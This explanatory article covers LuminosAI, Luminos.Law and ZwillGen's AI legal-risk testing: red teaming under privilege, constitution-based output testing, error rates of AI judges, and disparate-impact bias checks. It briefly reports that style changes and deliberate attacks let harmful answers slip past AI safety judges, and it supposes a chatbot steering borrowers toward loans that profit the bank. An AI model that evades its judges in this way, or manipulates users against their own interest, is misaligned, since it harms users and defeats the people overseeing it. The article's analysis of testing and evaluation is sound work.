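Starting with a list of harms makes sense because nobody can test everything a chatbot might write. But ranking them by liability puts the company's legal exposure first. A harm can be serious even when the victims have no good legal claim or never learn what caused it. The guide partly allows for this by including damage to reputation and false statements that break no particular law. In Burt's method, the client and its advisers decide what counts as a problem. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study based on 26 interviews and observation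 of three public events, raised the broader questions of who gets to make that decision and whose interests red teaming protects.

There is also no common standard for red teaming. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that policymakers and companies relied on the practice even though its meaning and its role in regulation were unclear. Microsoft's red team, which had tested more than 100 products, wrote in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that there were still many open questions about how to do it. Burt insists on written objectives and standard records, which make one company's tests easier to repeat. They don't make results comparable between companies, because each company can choose its own objectives and decide when to stop testing.

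### What privilege protects

Legal privilege can keep some lawyer-client communications and work out of court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made for legal advice, and can extend to experts the lawyer needs in order to give that advice. A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared because a lawsuit is expected. If the bank's lawyers ask data scientists to test the chatbot so the lawyers can advise on discrimination law, the bank has a reasonable argument for withholding the report from a customer who later sues.

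The bank could not hide the underlying facts this way. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the facts in them, so the customer's lawyers could still ask engineers how the chatbot behaved or have their own expert test it.

Hiring a law firm doesn't guarantee protection for the report either. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security company's report on a data breach, even though the bank's outside lawyers had directed the work, because the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway. That reasoning is a particular problem for routine red teaming, which a responsible company would do whether or not it expected a lawsuit. The protection is also weaker if the report circulates widely among engineers, who need it to fix the system. Hall and Burt cautiously described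 their services as "privileged to the extent feasible."

Privilege can also be inconvenient for the company. If the bank wants to use the report to show a court that it tested the chatbot carefully, it will usually have to waive privilege, and the other side may then be entitled to related documents that are less favorable.

The main drawback for the public is secrecy. Luminos.Law said it had red teamed "some of the highest profile GenAI systems in the world," but outsiders cannot check what it found or whether its clients fixed the problems. Someone harmed by a chatbot may never learn that the company knew about the fault.

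The usual reply is that companies test more candidly when the results are protected. Without privilege, a report that a hiring model disadvantages women could become evidence that the employer knew and did nothing, so a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test. This is plausible, though hard to verify when the tests are secret. It also explains only why a company would look for problems, not why it would spend money fixing them, and secrecy removes some of the pressure to do so. One compromise is to keep the lawyers' advice private but require companies to report specified test results to a regulator.

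## LuminosAI: turning legal review into software

In *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package*, Burt (2026) recalled that his law firm's clients were adopting more AI models than their own lawyers could keep up with, and that the firm could supply only so much expertise by hand. According to M13, clients were happy with the legal work but could not pay for all the advice they needed. The firm had already built some software, and Burt wanted to sell it more widely.

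That required a full team of developers and money from outside investors, which professional rules do not allow law firms to raise, Burt said in a Reuters report summarised in LegalTechTalk's *New AI legal risk company Luminos.AI spins off from DC law firm*. Under Washington's unusual ownership rule, Hall could become an owner because he worked for the firm, but people who only supply capital cannot. So Burt started a separate company with Mike Schiller, a former colleague and co-founder of Immuta.

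LuminosAI says it was founded in 2023, although Stanford CodeX's *Luminos*, an entry in an index of legal technology companies, gives 2022. The company launched publicly in April 2024 with $1.7 million. According to IAPP's *Luminos.AI wants to take on your AI management woes*, it then had six products, including tools for automated reports, bias calculations and managing legal privilege.

### The sale to ZwillGen

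The sale of the law firm closed on December 31, 2024, and ZwillGen announced it on January 8. The deal covered the firm's staff, technology and "proprietary processes," according to Bloomberg Law's *ZwillGen Adds Artificial Intelligence Expertise From Luminos.Law* (2025), and neither side gave a price. JD Journal's *ZwillGen Expands into AI and Privacy Law with Strategic Acquisition* (2025) reported that six lawyers and data scientists moved to ZwillGen. Brenda Leong became director of ZwillGen's new AI Division and Jey Kumarasamy its legal director, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *ZwillGen Launches AI Division in Washington, D.C*. The sale did not include LuminosAI, which Burt kept running. He also became an adviser to ZwillGen.

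The two businesses still work closely together. In July 2025 they released the ZwillGen Law Library. *Announcing the ZwillGen Law Library* (Burt, 2025) describes it as a way for LuminosAI's customers to automate legal assessments and tests under privilege. The library covers state AI laws, the EU AI Act, bias testing and the removal of identifying details from data. In March 2026 they added the Automated AI Governance Package, in which ZwillGen's lawyers write a customer's AI policies, vendor checks and incident response plans, and LuminosAI's software puts them into practice.

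ZwillGen also promised "automated certifications" for bias testing and de-identified data. Their value depends on whether the software relies on what the customer entered or a lawyer examines the system.

An affiliate of the law firm ZwillGen has invested in LuminosAI, though ZwillGen describes the company as independent. The arrangement makes commercial sense because LuminosAI gets rules written by practising lawyers and ZwillGen can serve clients who would not pay for a full manual review. But the investment gives ZwillGen a financial interest in a product its lawyers may recommend to clients.

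In February 2026 LuminosAI announced a funding round led by M13, with Bloomberg Beta, AME Cloud Ventures and several others, but did not give the amount. Three months earlier, WDCEP's *Capital Insights* (2025), a newsletter from Washington's economic development partnership, had reported a figure of $7.75 million, and M13's article about its investment links to a headline with the same number. The figure probably refers to the same round, but neither M13 nor LuminosAI has clearly said so.

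### What LuminosAI means by "alignment"

In AI research, alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, and much of the work is about systems more capable than today's. *What is an AI Alignment Platform?* (Burt, Lorica and Schiller, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, to mean a model's compliance with laws, regulations and the values of the company using it. The paper explicitly sets aside artificial general intelligence and "abstract society-level values alignment."

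They divided a model's objectives into things it should do and things it should not. Data scientists concentrate on the first kind, because a model that performs badly never launches. Responsibility for the second is scattered, with privacy officers, security staff and lawyers each using their own tools. The proposed platform would bring them together in three layers:

- A workflow layer tells each team what to do and when, and automatically approves systems that don't need a manual review.
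- A testing layer measures risks such as bias or the use of sensitive data, both before launch and afterwards.
- A reporting layer records the tests and any fixes in plain English.

A company can test whether a model meets this definition, but the definition leaves a lot out. A chatbot that steers borrowers towards the most profitable loan might comply with the law and the bank's values and still leave the borrowers worse off. A test of past outputs also cannot show how a model will behave in circumstances unlike any in the test, which is one of the main worries in alignment research.

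### From a law to a test

LuminosAI released Lighthouse, its main testing product, in February 2026. Lighthouse starts from a "constitution," a written set of rules drawn from law or policy. Anthropic had earlier used the word for the principles it trains its models to follow, but LuminosAI uses its constitutions to test systems built by other companies. In *The Future of AI Governance Is Here*, Burt (2026) said Lighthouse could test for any legal risk that someone can phrase as "Do this" or "Don't do this."

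Take the bank from the earlier example, which wants to check its loan chatbot. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The bank chooses the laws and policies that apply to it and leaves out the rest.
2. It turns them into specific rules, starting from a template or writing its own. One might be "Do not tell a customer that a loan is approved before the bank has approved it."
3. It supplies a batch of the chatbot's conversations, or has LuminosAI help generate some.
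4. The software checks the outputs against each rule.
5. The legal team gets a document laid out like a legal memo, with a "heat map" of the risks.
6. The engineers fix what they can, and the bank runs the test again.

Usually a technical team interprets a policy document and writes code to implement it. Burt promotes Lighthouse as a way to skip this translation. But somebody still has to turn the law into short rules, and that step requires most of the legal judgment. For example, "Do not mislead customers" is a declarative statement, but lawyers can argue for years about whether a particular sentence is misleading.

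Some legal duties do not concern outputs. LuminosAI's *Navigating the Global AI Regulatory Storm* uses California's AB 2013 as an example of a law that customers can switch on in their constitution. AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, and chatbot conversations cannot be used to check whether they have done so. The Law Library's documentation templates are better suited to such duties.

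Constitutions also need updating. The same article gives August 2, 2026, as the date for the EU's rules on high-risk AI, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Burt has argued that the usual alternatives miss too much. Many companies rely on guardrails, filters that block certain words or topics. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski pointed out that a chatbot can give plausible but wrong financial advice without using a single banned word. They added that red teaming concentrates on users trying to break the system, so it misses most problems in ordinary conversations. All three work for LuminosAI, which sells an alternative, but their argument is sound. In May 2026 the company added Monitors, which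 repeats its tests on live systems because a model's behaviour and the law can both change after launch.

LuminosAI says early customers cut approval times "from weeks to minutes." Elsewhere it says documenting compliance takes three to six days with Lighthouse, down from three to six months. The two claims may describe different tasks. The company does not name the customers or explain how it measured the time. Software can run a test in minutes, but how quickly a responsible person can approve a system depends on how many of the results need checking.

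### How far to trust an AI judge

No human could read everything a busy chatbot writes, so Burt and his co-authors proposed in 2024 that other AI systems score every output. A prototype from that year, Judicial AI, used a constitution to train an AI "judge," according to IAPP. With Lighthouse, Burt instead emphasises testing each provision directly. LuminosAI keeps the details of its method secret, but if the rules are separate from the judge, a bank can amend one without retraining anything.

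Either way, the judge will make mistakes, and these matter most when violations are rare. Suppose the bank tests 10,000 outputs and 100 of them (1%) break a rule. Its judge catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 outputs. The bank then gets 585 flags, of which 90 are right and 495 are wrong. If a lawyer spends five minutes on each flag, checking them all takes almost 49 hours. According to M13, one of LuminosAI's customers runs automated reviews every day, and a bank that did so with these figures would have that much checking to do each day.

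The ten missed violations are harder to deal with because they are hidden among 9,415 outputs that the judge passed. A lawyer who read 500 of those outputs at random would more likely than not find no violations. The bank would learn more by planting known violations and counting how many the judge caught.

In *Companies Aren't Getting AI Governance Wrong. They're Building the Wrong AI Evals*, Burt (2026) acknowledged both kinds of error and blamed the common practice of asking one model one broad question, such as "Is this response biased?" He recommended splitting each risk into many smaller ones, testing them separately and using several models. Gradient Flow's *What Workday, OpenAI, and a German court have in common* gave the example of an advertisement that might manipulate people. Separate tests would check for a fake countdown timer, a hidden renewal fee and a bait-and-switch price,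 so the product team would know what to fix.

Using several models can help, depending on how the company combines them. The table extends the bank's example to two equally good judges whose mistakes are unrelated.

| Method | Violations caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two judges, flag if both object | 81 | About 25 | 77% |
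| Two judges, flag if either objects | 99 | About 965 | 9% |

Requiring agreement removes nearly all the false alarms but almost doubles the number of missed violations, from 10 to 19. Real models' mistakes are also related, and a second judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the first would add nothing. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

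Splitting a risk into parts also has a drawback. If the bank replaced its broad question with 20 narrow ones, and each wrongly flagged only 1% of good outputs, about 18% of good outputs could get at least one flag. Each narrow test would need to be much more accurate than the broad one. That may be achievable, since a fake countdown timer is easier to recognise than "manipulation," but it needs evidence. Ben Lorica, who writes the newsletter Gradient Flow, found the case for Burt's method convincing but noted that the white paper behind it contained no controlled study. Lorica is not a disinterested source, as he co-wrote the 2024 post on alignment with Burt and Schiller.

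A judge's accuracy can also change with the material. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues found that changing the style of a model's answers could raise the share of harmful answers that AI safety judges missed by as much as 24 percentage points. In the bank's case, that would mean 34 missed violations instead of 10. Deliberate attacks fooled some judges into passing every harmful answer. Today's models are stronger than the ones in these studies and probably make fewer mistakes. Still, a customer would want recent error rates for its own kind of system, and LuminosAI's announcements don't include any. The company announced in *Luminos.AI Becomes First Vendor Certified* (2026) that the Ethical Tech Project had certified it. The certification assesses vendors against a checklist, which is useful but doesn't replace error rates.

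### The bias calculator and the four-fifths rule

Some kinds of discrimination are hard to find by checking outputs one at a time. A hiring model's rejection of one woman may look fine on its own, and the problem appears only when someone compares the model's decisions about many women and many men. LuminosAI has offered a "bias calculator" for testing AI systems since its launch.

Many such tests are based on disparate impact, a legal concept that covers unjustified disadvantages nobody intended. A common first check is the four-fifths rule, from 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection. It compares the rates at which an employer selects members of different groups, with the same 0.8 threshold as BNH.AI's FakeFinder audit.

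Suppose a model recommends 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women for interviews. Dividing the women's selection rate, 42%, by the men's, 60%, gives 0.70, so the model fails the check.

But neither failing nor passing the check settles whether the model is lawful. With 100 people in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 in each and the same rates, it would miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. If a large employer's model selected 60% of 10,000 men and 57% of 10,000 women, the ratio of 0.95 would easily pass, yet the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Even after applicants prove a disparity, the employer can argue that the model is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can then try to show that a less harmful alternative would have worked.

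Watkins, McKenna and Chen made this objection in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), arguing that computer scientists had taken one part of the law, named it the "disparate impact" metric and built it into popular fairness software without its legal context. A company run by a lawyer should be less prone to this mistake. Burt regards legal thresholds as a floor, so a company that meets them may still have reason to do better. That is the right way to use a number like 0.8, but companies will be tempted to stop when the software shows a pass at 0.81.

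In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its offices to close complaints that relied on the theory. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Job applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. A federal court has allowed a discrimination suit to proceed against Workday, which makes hiring software, so companies that supply these models may be liable along with the employers that use them. An employer that stopped testing because of the order could still face a lawsuit that outlasts federal regulators' current priorities.

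### From lawyers to everyone who builds AI

When M13 announced its investment, it described LuminosAI as "built by lawyers, for lawyers," but the company's home page is now aimed at "everyone who ships AI" and promises tests with no coding "or waiting for legal review." The customer describes an AI agent, and LuminosAI identifies the relevant risks, builds the test and returns a report with suggested fixes. LuminosAI's *Our Story* says that product managers, marketers and other people who can't write code now build much of the AI inside companies. It also says that asking one AI to grade another "doesn't work." This presumably refers to the single-judge tests that Burt criticised, since he recommends using several models.

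A marketer who builds a chatbot over a weekend is unlikely to hire a law firm, and some testing is better than none. But the test now depends on the marketer's description. Someone might describe an agent as answering questions about apartments and forget to mention that it also decides which callers get a viewing. That detail would make housing discrimination law relevant, and a lawyer would probably have asked about it. LuminosAI also tests only the inputs and outputs that a system records, so if an agent's log omits a payment or a deleted file, the test will miss it.

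The purpose of the reports has also changed. Burt promoted the Law Library partly because its tests ran under legal privilege. The home page now offers a report to share with a manager, the IT department "or anyone who asks." Sharing it with them would weaken any claim to privilege, and an injured customer's lawyer might then obtain a list of hundreds of flags that nobody followed up.
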